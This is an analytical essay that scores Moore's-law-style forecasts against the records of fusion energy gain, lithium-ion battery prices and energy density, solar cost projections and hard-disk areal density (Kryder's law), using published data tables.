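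Scientific energy gain, or Q, is the fusion power divided by the power used to heat the plasma. Q is 1 at breakeven and infinite at ignition. The triple product is only a rough guide to Q, because extra heat can't make up for poor density or confinement. Two runs listed in Wurzel and Hsu (2025), *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain as measured against the Lawson criteria*, show this. In 1995 Princeton's TFTR tokamak reached a triple product of 7.9, the highest of any tokamak, at 43 keV, but its Q was only 0.16. Two years later JET, the European tokamak in England, reached a Q of 0.63, still the tokamak record, with a triple product of about 4.7.

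### A doubling every 1.8 years

The comparison with Moore's law was in print by January 2004, in *Controlled fusion*, a Physics World review by Gia Tuong Hoang and Jean Jacquinot of the European fusion program. They called it "a little-known fact" that fusion was progressing slightly faster than other high technology, doubling every 1.8 years, compared with every 2 years for transistors and every 3 for the energy of particle accelerators. *What will we learn from ITER?* (Lister and Weisen, 2005) charted the three trends. A labeled version of the chart in *ITER rendez-vous with a planetary challenge* (Lister, 2007) runs from the Soviet T-3 tokamak of the late 1960s to Japan's JT-60U in the 1990s.

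The claimed margin over Moore's law is small, 47% a year against 41%, and accounts of the same history differ by more than that. The Physics World article also says the triple product has grown by "almost four orders of magnitude" since the late 1960s. Over thirty years, that is a doubling about every 2.2 years, slower than Moore's law. Lister and Weisen give six orders of magnitude in thirty years, or a doubling every 1.5 years. A scientist in ITER's *On the road to Geneva ... once more* puts the growth at a factor of ten per decade since the 1950s, or a doubling every three years, and calls even that comparable to Moore's law.

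Wurzel and Hsu's compilation of published results allows a check. These are selected tokamak records, with the doubling time since the row above:

| Tokamak | Year | Temperature (keV) | Triple product (10^20 keV·s/m³) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-3 | 1969 | 0.3 | 0.0002 | – |
| PLT | 1976 | 1.5 | 0.032 | 1.0 years |
| Alcator C | 1984 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 years |
| TFTR | 1995 | 43 | 7.9 | 4 years |
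| SPARC (projected) | 2027 | 20 | 62 | 11 years |

Between 1969 and 1995 the triple product grew about 40,000-fold, doubling every 1.7 years, so Hoang and Jacquinot were close. Other endpoints give similar results. Starting from ZETA, a British machine of 1957, gives a doubling time of 1.9 years. For JT-60U in 1996, an International Atomic Energy Agency lecture lists a triple product of 15, while Wurzel and Hsu, who convert confinement times to a common definition, list 5.1. Ending with the higher figure still gives 1.7 years. Shiltsev (2011), in *On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems*, fitted a curve to the same chart and also got about 1.7 years, compared with 1.9 for transistors.

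More than four-fifths of the doublings came before 1984. From then until 1995 the triple product grew about 19% a year, less than half the rate of Moore's law, and after that tokamaks set no more records. The triple product exaggerates the slowdown, because Alcator C's plasma was far too cold for a reactor and TFTR's was not. Raising the temperature nearly thirtyfold was a large part of the progress in those years, but most of that gain doesn't show up in the triple product because density times confinement time fell. Even so, the latest decade of data available in 2004 did not show a doubling every 1.8 years. Janeschitz (2009) was still showing the comparison with Moore's law in a talk on ITER.

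### Larger machines

By the 1990s the biggest tokamaks had the density and temperature a reactor needs. Lister and Weisen explain that the confinement time was still about ten times too short, and that the reliable way to lengthen it was to build a bigger machine, because heat takes longer to leak out of a larger plasma. IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history from a US think tank, gives a rule of thumb that doubling the radius might quadruple the confinement time, though doubling the radius also multiplies the volume by eight. Lister and Weisen estimate that a tokamak that reached a temperature of 1 keV cost about €5 million, while the next step up from JET would cost €500 million a year for ten years.

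That next step is ITER, an international tokamak in the south of France with about ten times JET's plasma volume and a target gain of 10. According to IFP's history of the project, the first full design, in 1997, was for a $10 billion machine due in 2008. Governments balked at the price, the United States withdrew for several years, and the remaining partners redesigned ITER at about half the cost. Construction began in 2006, with completion planned for 2016. By 2024 the expected date was 2035 and the official cost was $22 billion. Wurzel and Hsu put its full performance, a triple product of 74, in 2039. In the same ITER interview that compared fusion with Moore's law, a second scientist, Campbell, conceded that the plot had "sort of saturated" and said this was why ITER was being built.

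Chipmakers also faced rising costs, but they had something to sell at each stage. The Economist's *Bouillabaisse sushi* (2004) made this objection within weeks of Hoang and Jacquinot's article. It called the analogy "specious" because even primitive chips found a market, whereas fusion earns nothing until a reactor is powerful and reliable enough. *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (2024) makes the same point about chips, though it considers the tokamak researchers' pride in their growth rate justified. Sales of one generation of chips could pay for the next, while each new tokamak needed new government approval.

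IFP also argues that Moore's law is the wrong benchmark for a technology that doesn't work yet. If a machine barely works, it will still barely work after its performance doubles, and technologies at that stage usually improve much faster than Moore's law. The range of Marconi's radio grew from about 30 feet in 1894 to 2,100 miles in 1901, doubling every four and a half months. The power of fission reactors rose 20 million-fold between 1942 and 1954, doubling every six months. These are famous successes, so they overstate how fast young technologies normally improve, but they do show that beating Moore's law isn't especially impressive when a technology starts near zero.

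Some private fusion companies could make the same claim today. In Wurzel and Hsu's data, TAE Technologies' best triple product rose 57-fold between 2017 and 2021, doubling every eight months, but was still about 3,400 times lower than TFTR's. Zap Energy's doubled every 1.6 years between 2018 and 2022 but was still more than 600 times lower than TFTR's, and that figure relies on an assumed confinement time.

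### Laser fusion

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fires 192 laser beams at a metal sleeve that holds a fuel capsule the size of a peppercorn. The capsule implodes and burns in less than a billionth of a second. Because NIF doesn't use magnets to hold the fuel, as tokamaks do, its results don't extend the tokamak trend, though writers sometimes put both on one chart.

NIF's gain was 0.03 in 2017. It rose to 0.69 in August 2021, passed breakeven at 1.5 in December 2022, and reached 4.13 in April 2025. From 2021 to 2025 the gain doubled about every 1.4 years, faster than Moore's law. The triple product showed none of this improvement: Wurzel and Hsu give 170 for the best shot of 2017 and 160 for the one in August 2021, whose gain was more than twenty times higher. The later shot was much hotter, but the burning fuel blew itself apart sooner, which shortened the confinement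 time. Wurzel and Hsu therefore stop using the triple product for NIF at that point.

NIF's gain is the fusion energy released divided by the laser energy that reaches the target. This follows a definition of ignition that the US National Academies adopted in 1997, and it makes sense for physicists because it separates the behavior of the fuel from the efficiency of the laser. The electricity used matters little for nuclear weapons research, which is NIF's main purpose, but it matters a great deal for a power plant. John Holdren, a physicist who was President Obama's science adviser, compares the electricity a shot could generate with the electricity it uses in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026). The record shot released 8.6 megajoules, which might make 5 megajoules of electricity, about an eightieth of what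 the shot consumed.

If the laser turned a tenth of its electricity into light, instead of about half a percent, that 80-fold shortfall would shrink to about fourfold, so this gap may be the easier one to close. Holdren adds that NIF fires at most about two shots a day, while a power plant would need about ten a second, and that the plant's fuel capsules would have to cost a few cents each instead of about $10,000. The JET tokamak also fell far short. In its highest-energy run, in 2023, the whole machine drew about 500 megawatts of electricity, roughly 70 times what its fusion power could have generated.

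### Dates for fusion electricity

In 1976, US researchers drew up a plan that tied the date of a demonstration reactor to the budget. According to IFP, the plan put the reactor in 1990 with the most generous funding, in 2005 with a slower program, and never with funding at the existing level. Congress wrote a target of 2000 into law in 1980, but the law's provisions never took effect, according to a history published by the American Nuclear Society. Hoang and Jacquinot expected ITER to start in 2015. Pitts and colleagues, writing two years after them, expected it to start in 2016 and thought a demonstration power plant could follow by 2035.

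| Forecast made in | What it promised | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | US demonstration reactor between 1990 and 2005, depending on funding | No such reactor |
| 1980 | US demonstration plant by 2000 | No such plant |
| 1997 | First ITER design complete in 2008 | Smaller design still under construction |
| 2004 | ITER running in 2015 | Completion expected around 2035 |
| 2006 | Demonstration plant by 2035 | ITER, the step before it, unfinished |

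In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) fitted curves to 45 published statements from 1985 to 2022. They conclude that the joke about fusion always being 30 years away is wrong. By their estimates, the first fusion electricity was expected in 19.3 years as of 1993, 28.3 as of 2003, 27.8 as of 2013 and 17.8 as of 2023, which gives dates of about 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. The expected date therefore moved back about 29 years between 1993 and 2013, then stayed the same for the next ten years. This is weak evidence that expectations have settled, because the curve fits loosely and they counted some versions of the joke as forecasts.

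A reader with 60 years in the field wrote in a letter to Physics Today (*Fusion power's future*) that the promised wait for fusion power had always matched the age of the program, so when the program was 20 years old, fusion was 20 years away. The reader added that people used to joke the same way about electric rocket engines, which now propel hundreds of spacecraft.

The nearest real test is SPARC, a tokamak from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which has raised more than $2 billion since 2018. New superconducting tape allows much stronger magnets, which can hold a denser plasma in a smaller machine. SPARC's projected confinement time is about a fifth of ITER's, but its density is four times as high, so its triple product could reach 62, enough for a power plant by Wurzel's figure. Wurzel and Hsu list SPARC for 2027, but it is an experiment and won't generate electricity. Holdren, who has worked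 on fusion since the 1960s, would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050.

### Did the money run out?

Fusion researchers reply that governments never paid for the program behind these missed dates. Robert Goldston, then head of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, told The Economist that a 1980 forecast of an ITER-like machine by the early 2000s had assumed that the US fusion budget would triple. The budget fell to a third instead. IFP's account supports this. US fusion funding peaked in 1984 at $468.5 million, then sank below the level at which the 1976 planners had expected never to get a reactor. Congress and the administration canceled one proposed successor to TFTR after another, and in 1986 they scrapped a large, completed magnetic mirror machine in California before it had run an experiment.

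This is a good defense of the 1976 dates, which were explicitly conditional on money that never came. It also explains why nobody built a larger tokamak in the 1990s. It works less well for the machines that governments did pay for. TFTR and JET were both meant to break even, but their best gains, reached after about a decade of operation, were 0.28 and 0.63. Growth in the triple product had also slowed while these machines were new, before the deepest funding cuts. ITER's completion date slipped by 19 years after construction began, even as its budget grew. US funding for laser fusion nearly tripled between 1995 and 1999, but NIF opened seven years late at about twice the planned cost. In 2011 a senior Energy Department official said that "some science discovery may be required," and NIF did not achieve ignition until 13 years after it opened.

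With more money, the next tokamak record would probably have come a decade or more earlier, but there is little reason to think the doubling time would have stayed at 1.8 years. If the trend depended on growing budgets, extrapolating it meant predicting what governments would spend.

### Scoring the claim

Hoang and Jacquinot's claim passes the first of the three tests as a statement about the average rate since 1969, though it was badly out of date as a description of progress at the time. It fails the test of duration outright. The claim rested on about thirty years of data, so the rate had to last until the late 2020s to pass, but tokamaks had stopped setting records before the article appeared.

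The power plant is also behind the trend. If the triple product had kept doubling every 1.8 years, it would have risen from TFTR's 7.9 to the 50 that a power plant needs in about five years, by 2000. Hoang and Jacquinot said only that "the next few decades" would bring a plant, so strictly the date they missed is ITER's. If SPARC performs as projected in 2027, the triple product's average doubling time since 1969 will be 3.2 years.

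## Batteries and solar panels: slower than Moore's law, faster than experts expected

Unlike fusion, batteries had customers at every stage. Lithium-ion cells went on sale in 1991 and powered phones and laptops long before they powered many cars. Promoters still promised more than the cells could deliver, and one prominent entrepreneur invoked Moore's law. Over the long run, neither the price of batteries nor their energy density (the energy they store per kilogram or per liter) has improved nearly as fast as Moore's law. But battery prices fell 93% between 2010 and 2025, and solar power got cheaper at a similar rate, while most official and expert forecasters expected much smaller declines.

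### Promises of cheaper and lighter batteries

Shai Agassi founded Better Place, a company that planned to sell electric driving by the mile and swap drivers' empty batteries for charged ones. The company would own the batteries, so its costs depended on how quickly battery prices fell. CleanTechnica's *Car 2.0 Overview* (2011) reports that Agassi relied on Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, to predict a cost of 2 cents a mile in 2020. GreenMonk gives his figures as 8 cents for 2010 and 4 cents for 2015.

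These figures halve every five years. If they halved every two, as under Moore's law, 8 cents would have fallen to a quarter of a cent by 2020. Agassi's forecast invoked Moore's law but used a much slower rate, which was about right for batteries. Its weak point was electricity, which doesn't get cheaper when batteries do. In CleanTechnica's example, a Tesla Roadster uses about 180 watt-hours (Wh) a mile and electricity costs 15 cents a kilowatt-hour (kWh). That comes to 2.7 cents a mile, so at that price even free batteries would not have met the target. Better Place went bankrupt in 2013.

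Other promises were about energy density. In February 2012 a California start-up called Envia Systems announced a rechargeable battery that stored 400 Wh per kilogram, which it called a record. That March, *Startup announces big breakthrough for electric vehicle batteries* (Hull, 2012) reported that Envia expected the battery to lead to a 300-mile car for about $25,000. General Motors and a US government research agency had both put money into the company. By December 2013 Envia had been unable to reproduce its prototype's results, according to Physics Today (2013).

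Fortune (2013) reported that the venture capitalist John Doerr told a conference in September 2013 that a start-up in his portfolio had tripled battery life in the lab, but declined to name the company. Two years later another start-up, 24M, described its cheaper cell as the biggest advance in lithium-ion technology in more than two decades, according to Fortune (2015). Doerr gave no date for a product, and 24M's "vastly cheaper" is too vague to score.

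Some people in the industry were more careful. Winfried Wilcke managed IBM's Battery 500 project, which aimed to develop a battery that could take a car 500 miles. "Forget Moore's Law — it's nothing like that," he said, as quoted in Electric Vehicles Cars Bikes Blog's *According to IBM Electric Car Batteries will not follow Moore’s Law* (2010). He thought lithium-ion technology had been "completely flat since 2003".

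### Why a battery can't improve by shrinking

The best-known argument against a Moore's law for batteries comes from Fred Schlachter, a physicist retired from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. He made it briefly in a 2012 article for the American Physical Society and again in 2013 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Scientific American's *Moore's Law and battery technology* quotes the main passage. Schlachter argues that electrons take up no space on a chip, so the only limit on the size of a transistor is how finely a manufacturer can draw it. In a battery, the ions that carry charge take up space, as do the electrodes and the electrolyte between them.

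A transistor half as long and half as wide still works as a switch, so four fit where one did before, but halving the size of a battery also halves the energy it stores. That energy is the charge that moves between the electrodes multiplied by the voltage. The charge depends on how many lithium ions the electrodes can hold, and the voltage depends on the chemical reaction, so making the parts smaller doesn't let the same amount of material store more energy.

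A rough calculation shows how tight this limit is. The first commercial lithium-ion cells used lithium cobalt oxide for the positive electrode. One kilogram of it contains enough lithium to carry 274 ampere-hours of charge, but only about half can leave and return repeatedly without damaging the crystal. That leaves 137 ampere-hours, and holding the lithium that moves across takes another 0.37 kg of graphite, the usual negative electrode. At 3.7 volts, the pair stores about 507 Wh in 1.37 kg, or 370 Wh per kilogram. The metal foils, electrolyte and casing add weight but no energy, so no cell made with these two materials could reach Envia's 400 Wh per kilogram. A large improvement requires different materials, which is what Schlachter meant by "a different chemistry".

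New battery chemistries take a long time to develop. Schlachter recalled that participants at a 2009 IBM symposium on lithium-air batteries saw no fundamental obstacle to storing ten times as much energy per unit weight. By the 2012 symposium in the same series, the optimism had "all but vanished". Lithium-air cells need a supply of compressed air free of water and carbon dioxide, and a General Motors manager said the company wasn't investing in them. IBM researchers had pointed out in 2010 that lithium-ion batteries took nearly 35 years of research to start entering cars.

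Schlachter expected batteries' low energy density and high cost to keep all-electric cars from replacing the main American family car "in the foreseeable future". A kilogram of gasoline holds 47.5 megajoules (MJ), and a kilogram of the Chevrolet Volt's battery pack held about 0.3. Since an electric motor wastes much less energy than a gasoline engine, Schlachter estimated that a battery with a fifth of gasoline's energy density would give a car the same range. That is 9.5 MJ per kilogram, about 32 times the energy density of the Volt's pack.

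The argument about ions explains the first of these obstacles much better than the second. Relying on ions limits how much energy fits into a kilogram of battery, but has little bearing on how cheaply a factory can make that kilogram. Chemistry eventually limits the price too, because each kilowatt-hour takes a certain amount of lithium and other materials, but in 2012 prices were still far above that limit.

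### Price and energy density since 1991

Estimates of how fast batteries have improved vary widely. *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2020) found that the price data behind earlier studies implied declines of 8.8% to 29% a year. At 29% a year, prices halve every two years, which matches Moore's law. But the paper traces this highest estimate, an outlier, to a short data series that covered only cells for cars. Japanese government data similarly show the price of car cells dropping sharply from 2012 to 2015 and more gradually afterwards.

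Ziegler and Trancik used original sources where they could, combined 25 price series, adjusted them for inflation and separated cylindrical cells from the rest. They found that the price per kilowatt-hour had fallen about 97% since 1991, and by 13% a year between 1992 and 2016. For energy density, they compiled 1,716 records of individual cells and tracked the 98th percentile. The density figures therefore describe nearly the best cells on sale each year, while the prices are averages.

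The research firm BloombergNEF has surveyed the price of complete battery packs (cells plus housing) since 2010. *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* (McKerracher, 2025) reports that the price fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, adjusted for inflation. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) puts the 2026 price 92% below the 2010 level. The table converts price declines into growth in the battery capacity that a dollar buys, to make all the rates comparable with Moore's law.

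| Measure | Period | Improvement | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell capacity per dollar | 1992–2016 | 29-fold | 15% | 4.9 years |
| Pack capacity per dollar | 2010–2025 | 13.6-fold | 19% | 4.0 years |
| Pack capacity per dollar | 2010–2026 | 12.5-fold | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Energy per liter | 1991–2018 | 3.5-fold | 4.7% | 15 years |
| Energy per kilogram | 1991–2018 | 3.1-fold | 4.3% | 16 years |
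| Moore's law | – | – | 41% | 2 years |

Battery prices improved at less than half the rate of Moore's law, and energy density at about a ninth. If energy per kilogram had doubled every two years from 80 Wh in 1991, a kilogram of battery in 2018 would have held 70 times as much energy as a kilogram of gasoline. It held about 250 Wh. On the measured trend, the best commercial cells would reach Envia's 400 Wh per kilogram in about 2029, about 17 years after the announcement. *There is a Moore's Law for batteries* (2013), the blog Long Tail Pipe's reply to Schlachter, was closer to the truth. It argued that such a law exists but that capacity takes ten years or more to double.

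One objection to these figures is that they measure price and energy density separately. Phone makers want cells that are both cheap and small, and may have accepted higher prices to get smaller ones. Ziegler and Trancik tried to account for both by dividing price by energy density. This combined measure fell 17% a year, halving every 3.7 years. They acknowledge that giving the two qualities equal weight is arbitrary. Even this faster rate is about half that of Moore's law.

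By the same reasoning, they suggested in 2020 that batteries for the power grid, where size and weight hardly matter, might get cheaper faster. Their prices did fall faster for a while. McKerracher reports that the price of packs for stationary storage fell 45% in 2025, to $70 per kilowatt-hour, which made them the cheapest kind for the first time. Many used lithium iron phosphate, which stores less energy per kilogram than the cobalt and nickel chemistries but needs cheaper raw materials.

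The average price of a battery pack then rose 5%, from a restated $111 per kWh in 2025 to $117 in 2026, according to BloombergNEF's survey of December 1, 2026. It was only the second annual increase since 2010. Stationary packs rose 23% to $89, while packs for electric cars rose 2% to $104, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). Demand for storage in China exceeded expectations while material prices and taxes rose, and tariffs pushed the North American average up 16% to $145. After inflation, packs were only about 3% cheaper in 2026 than in 2024.

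Evelina Stoikou, who heads BloombergNEF's research on battery supply chains, considers this normal for a maturing industry. She told Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up*, that policy and swings in demand don't usually change the course of prices over five or ten years. BloombergNEF still expects prices to fall, but more gradually than before, which fits the experience curve. Ziegler and Trancik estimate that the price of a cell falls about 20% each time the total number made doubles, so halving the price takes about three doublings. Each doubling tends to take longer as the industry grows.

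### Forecasts that were too cautious

Promoters overestimated batteries, but official forecasters underestimated solar power. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from integrated assessment models, the large simulations of energy, economy and climate that inform climate policy. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year and no projection reached 6%, but the cost fell 15% a year.

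| | Decline a year | Total fall in ten years | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% | 26 years |
| Upper limit of projections | 6% | 46% | 11 years |
| Actual cost | 15% | 80% | 4.3 years |

The projected cost declines were far too small even compared with solar power's own past. Way and colleagues found that the costs of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries had been falling by roughly 10% a year for several decades. A modeler in 2010 who extended that trend would have predicted a 65% fall over ten years, which is still too small but much closer than any of the 2,905 projections. Many of the models also included a minimum cost for solar power, which ruled out a continuation of the trend.

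Way and colleagues' own method extends the experience curve and adds random shocks, which gives a range of possible costs instead of a single figure. They tested it by using past data to forecast the costs of more than 50 technologies and comparing the forecasts with what happened. They then estimated the cost of the world's energy system under three scenarios, and found that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars over continuing to rely on fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage. This conclusion depends on costs continuing to fall as production grows, which the older models had assumed would not happen.

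The modelers may have been unusually bad at forecasting, and specialists might have done better. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng and colleagues, 2021) tested this for six energy technologies. It compared expert elicitations, in which researchers ask specialists for a likely future cost and a range around it, with forecasts from two simple models. One model assumed that cost falls by a fixed percentage a year, and the other used the experience curve. The models used only data from before each forecast date, and Meng and colleagues scored all the forecasts against actual costs in 2019.

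The simple models' ranges included the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer to it. But both the experts and the models predicted too little progress for almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector during those years. If so, part of the experts' error came from failing to foresee subsidies, not from misjudging the technology. The six technologies are also much weaker evidence than six independent cases would be, because they come from one sector and were all tested against the same year.

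Social pressure may also make experts' forecasts too cautious. "Experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz, even though the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast. Gambhir also warned that prices could reach a floor, and solar prices did rise in early 2021 when polysilicon, the main raw material, became more expensive.

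In 2014 the technology columnist Christopher Mims wrote that breakthroughs in energy storage "aren't coming", at least in the foreseeable future (Physics Today, 2014). He may well have been right about breakthroughs, but battery prices fell by most of their 2014 value without one. According to MIT News, the price decline that Ziegler and Trancik measured was much faster than many analysts had claimed and comparable to that of solar panels, which some had considered a special case.

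Forecasters are sometimes too optimistic, though. In December 2025 BloombergNEF expected the average pack price to fall to $105 in 2026, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025), and the actual price was 11% higher. Fusion researchers were too optimistic for half a century. They were predicting when an unbuilt machine would work, while solar and battery forecasters were predicting the prices of products that factories were already making in growing numbers. A long price record is a much better basis for a forecast, and most of the experts gave it too little weight.

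### Transforming an industry at a quarter of a doubling a year

Energy density mattered less for electric cars than Schlachter expected. Batteries didn't have to match gasoline's energy density, because carmakers could fit a large, heavy battery once it was cheap enough. At average prices, a 60 kWh pack, enough for a mid-size car, would have cost about $88,000 in 2010 and $6,500 in 2025. If prices had followed Moore's law, the same pack would have cost about $490 in 2025. That would have saved a car buyer only about $6,000 more, on top of the $81,500 saved by the actual fall in prices.

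McKerracher reports that by late 2025, electric cars in China cost no more than comparable gasoline cars in almost every segment of the market. They still cost more in Europe and North America, where batteries were about 50% more expensive than in China. Schlachter's forecast was about American family cars, and it has held up better for those than for cars in China, the world's largest car market.

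Cheap batteries also opened a market that hardly existed when Schlachter wrote. In October 2026, BloombergNEF expected energy storage installations to grow 45% that year (Colthorpe, 2026, *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026*). The same month, it raised its US forecast by 30% because data-center operators had begun placing firm orders (Martucci, 2026, *BNEF ups US energy storage deployment forecast by 30%*). Some American factories have switched from making car batteries to making storage batteries to meet demand.

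### Scoring the claims

The claim that batteries follow a Moore's law fails the first of the three tests. It was never true of energy density, and it was true of price only in short or selectively chosen data series. Envia's claim also fails this test, because the company could not repeat its own measurement.

Agassi's forecast does better when judged by its numbers rather than its label. Its rate, a halving every five years, matched the record of cell prices at the time, and pack prices then fell slightly faster, so the rate passes the first two tests for batteries. The predicted outcome, driving at 2 cents a mile by 2020, fails at CleanTechnica's electricity price, and the company that promised it closed in 2013.

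The slower trend that Ziegler and Trancik measured has a 24-year record, so it would have to continue until 2040 to pass the test of duration. Prices have fallen only slightly since 2024, but that period is too short to show that the trend has ended. Battery prices halved about every four years and energy density took about fifteen years to double, which was already enough to make electric cars competitive in China.

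## Hard disks: Kryder's law and its end

Trusting a long record would have improved battery and solar forecasts, but it led to a large error for hard disks, whose record was even longer. Engineers had raised the density of stored data about 50-million-fold between 1956 and 2005, and density was still growing roughly 40% a year when two researchers extended the trend in 2009. They projected that by 2020 a small drive would hold about 40 terabytes (TB) and cost about $40. In 2020, a drive of that design held about 2 TB.

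### Bits per square inch

A hard disk drive contains one or more spinning disks with a thin magnetic coating. A head flies just above each surface and magnetizes tiny regions in one of two directions, which stand for 0 and 1. Areal density is the number of these bits per unit of surface, usually a square inch. It equals the number of bits per inch of track multiplied by the number of tracks per inch of radius. IBM's RAMAC of 1956, the first hard disk, had 100 bits per inch and 20 tracks per inch, or 2,000 bits per square inch, according to *2014*, an entry in the Computer History Museum's history of storage.

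Disks could improve faster than chips partly because the head determines where each bit goes, so the coating can be a uniform film. A disk maker needs only one very small head per surface, whereas a chipmaker has to pattern every transistor. Smaller bits give weaker signals, and in the 1990s manufacturers adopted magnetoresistive heads, which can detect much fainter signals. The electrical resistance of these heads changes in a magnetic field. The museum credits them, along with better disk coatings and electronics, with raising annual growth from about 25% to 60%. In the fastest years, according to Deng, bits per inch of track grew 30% a year and tracks per inch grew 50%. Together, those gains nearly double areal density every year.

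The table combines the museum's early densities with later ones from Scientific American, the technology site HotHardware and IBM.

| Period | Bits per square inch, start to end | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1971 | 2,000 to 780,000 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| 1971–1990 | 780,000 to 100 million | 29% | 2.7 years |
| 1990–2005 | 100 million to 110 billion | 60% | 1.5 years |
| 2005–2012 | 110 billion to 620 billion | 28% | 2.8 years |
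| 2012–2025 | 620 billion to 2,130 billion | 10% | 7.3 years |

Hard disks improved much faster than Moore's law between 1990 and 2005, but more slowly in the two decades before. The museum calculates that they improved by an average of 41% a year from 1957 to 2015, the same rate as Moore's law.

The slowdown was probably more abrupt than the table suggests. The Computer History Museum's *2023* describes decades of 40% annual growth, followed by single-digit growth since about 2010. At 40% a year, density would have risen from 110 billion in 2005 to about 590 billion in 2010, leaving almost no growth between then and early 2012. Estimates of the rate since 2012 vary a little with the endpoints. *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026), an IBM survey of the densest products shipped, gives 8.5% a year from 2012 to 2025. The storage engineer David Rosenthal reads about 11% off the survey's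 chart in *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (DSHR's Blog, 2026).

### What Kryder claimed

Kryder's law got its name in August 2005 from *Kryder's Law*, a Scientific American profile of Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. Its subheading called the doubling of processor speed every 18 months "a snail's pace" compared with the growth of disk capacity. The article's evidence was a 1,000-fold increase in capacity "inside of a decade and a half", a rate that Gordon Moore had called "flabbergasting". But a 1,000-fold increase is ten doublings, and ten doublings in 15 years is one every 18 months, the same rate as for processors. The 50-million-fold increase since 1956 was slower, at one doubling every 23 months. By these figures, disks had outpaced Moore's law only if the law means doubling every two years.

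Later versions of Kryder's law differ in their rates by almost a factor of two. Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* (2008) gives a 1,000-fold increase every 10.5 years, or a doubling every 13 months, and adds that the industry hadn't "come close". That rate matches the fastest years in Deng's figures, so someone may have mistaken a brief peak for the trend. The Register (2014) says density more than doubles every two years.

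Kryder's own forecasts in the profile were more modest than either the headline or the 13-month version. He expected 400 or 500 gigabits (billion bits) per square inch within four years and a terabit, or 1,000 gigabits, in about six. Seagate was then shipping 110-gigabit drives, so his forecasts implied growth of roughly 40% to 45% a year. The first forecast probably came true, since 40% annual growth gives about 420 gigabits in 2009. The terabit came in April 2014, about three years late, in a Seagate drive that overlapped its tracks like roof shingles to fit more data.

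Kryder also predicted that within a few years the average American consumer would own 10 to 20 disk drives, as they spread into phones, cameras, cars and appliances. Phones and cameras came to use flash memory instead, which stores data in transistors and has no moving parts. By mid-2026, about 89% of the capacity Seagate shipped was in drives for data centers (Mellor 2026, *Seagate HAMRing customers*).

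### A 40-terabyte drive for $40

By 2009 Kryder was at Carnegie Mellon University, asking whether any newer kind of memory could replace hard disks by 2020. To compare the alternatives with disks, Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives*, assumed that disk density would keep growing about 40% a year. That led to their projection of the 40 TB drive for $40, with two 2.5-inch disks, the size used in laptops.

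Two 2.5-inch disks held about 2 TB in 2020. This estimate is based on a 2015 Toshiba disk, which TweakTown reports held 0.75 TB at one terabit per square inch, and on the density of conventional recording, which had reached only about 1.2 terabits per square inch by 2023. The blog post *Storage prices have sort of stopped dropping* found that $40 bought a 0.5 TB desktop drive in December 2020, an eightieth of the forecast. Bigger drives cost less per terabyte, but even the cheapest storage was about $19 a terabyte.

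| | Forecast for 2020 | Actual in 2020 | Largest drive in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disks | Two, 2.5-inch | Two, 2.5-inch | Ten, 3.5-inch |
| Capacity | 40 TB | About 2 TB | 44 TB |
| Capacity per disk | 20 TB | About 1 TB | 4.4 TB |
| Price per terabyte | $1 | $19 (cheapest at retail) | $15 (industry average, 2025) |

Seagate (2026) announced a 44 TB drive in March for two large cloud companies. A single drive has therefore passed 40 TB, six years later than predicted, but it is a bulky data-center product with five times as many disks as the forecast assumed. At the 2025 average price, 40 TB would cost $600.

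Most of the error came from the assumed growth rate. Over eleven years, density grows 40-fold at 40% a year but less than threefold at 10%. The starting point was also too high, because 40 TB in 2020 implies a two-disk drive of about 1 TB in 2009. HotHardware's *Seagate Reaches 1 Terabit Per Square Inch Milestone* gives 0.75 TB as the most a 2.5-inch drive could hold even in 2012. *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a news report on the paper, gives the forecast as "more than 14 TB" instead of 40, which would still be seven times too high.

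The paper's main conclusion held up much better than its numbers. Kryder and Kim thought that solid-state memory would struggle to compete with disks on cost per terabyte, and in 2025 flash still cost about $66 a terabyte, against $15 for disks. But their reasoning about technical limits was wrong. They expected flash to reach its limits before 2020 and assumed that disk makers would get past theirs. Flash makers got around their limit by stacking memory cells vertically, and flash density grew 31% a year from 2012 to 2025, more than three times as fast as disk density.

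### Why smaller bits forget

Each bit on a disk covers a patch of tiny magnetic grains. A grain stays magnetized in one direction because reversing it takes energy, equal to KV, where V is its volume and K measures how strongly the material resists reversal. Heat keeps jostling the grain with an energy of about kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The average time before a grain flips by itself is

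t = t₀ · e^(KV/kT)

where t₀ is about a billionth of a second. If KV is 40 times kT, the grain lasts about seven years. Halve its volume and it lasts half a second.

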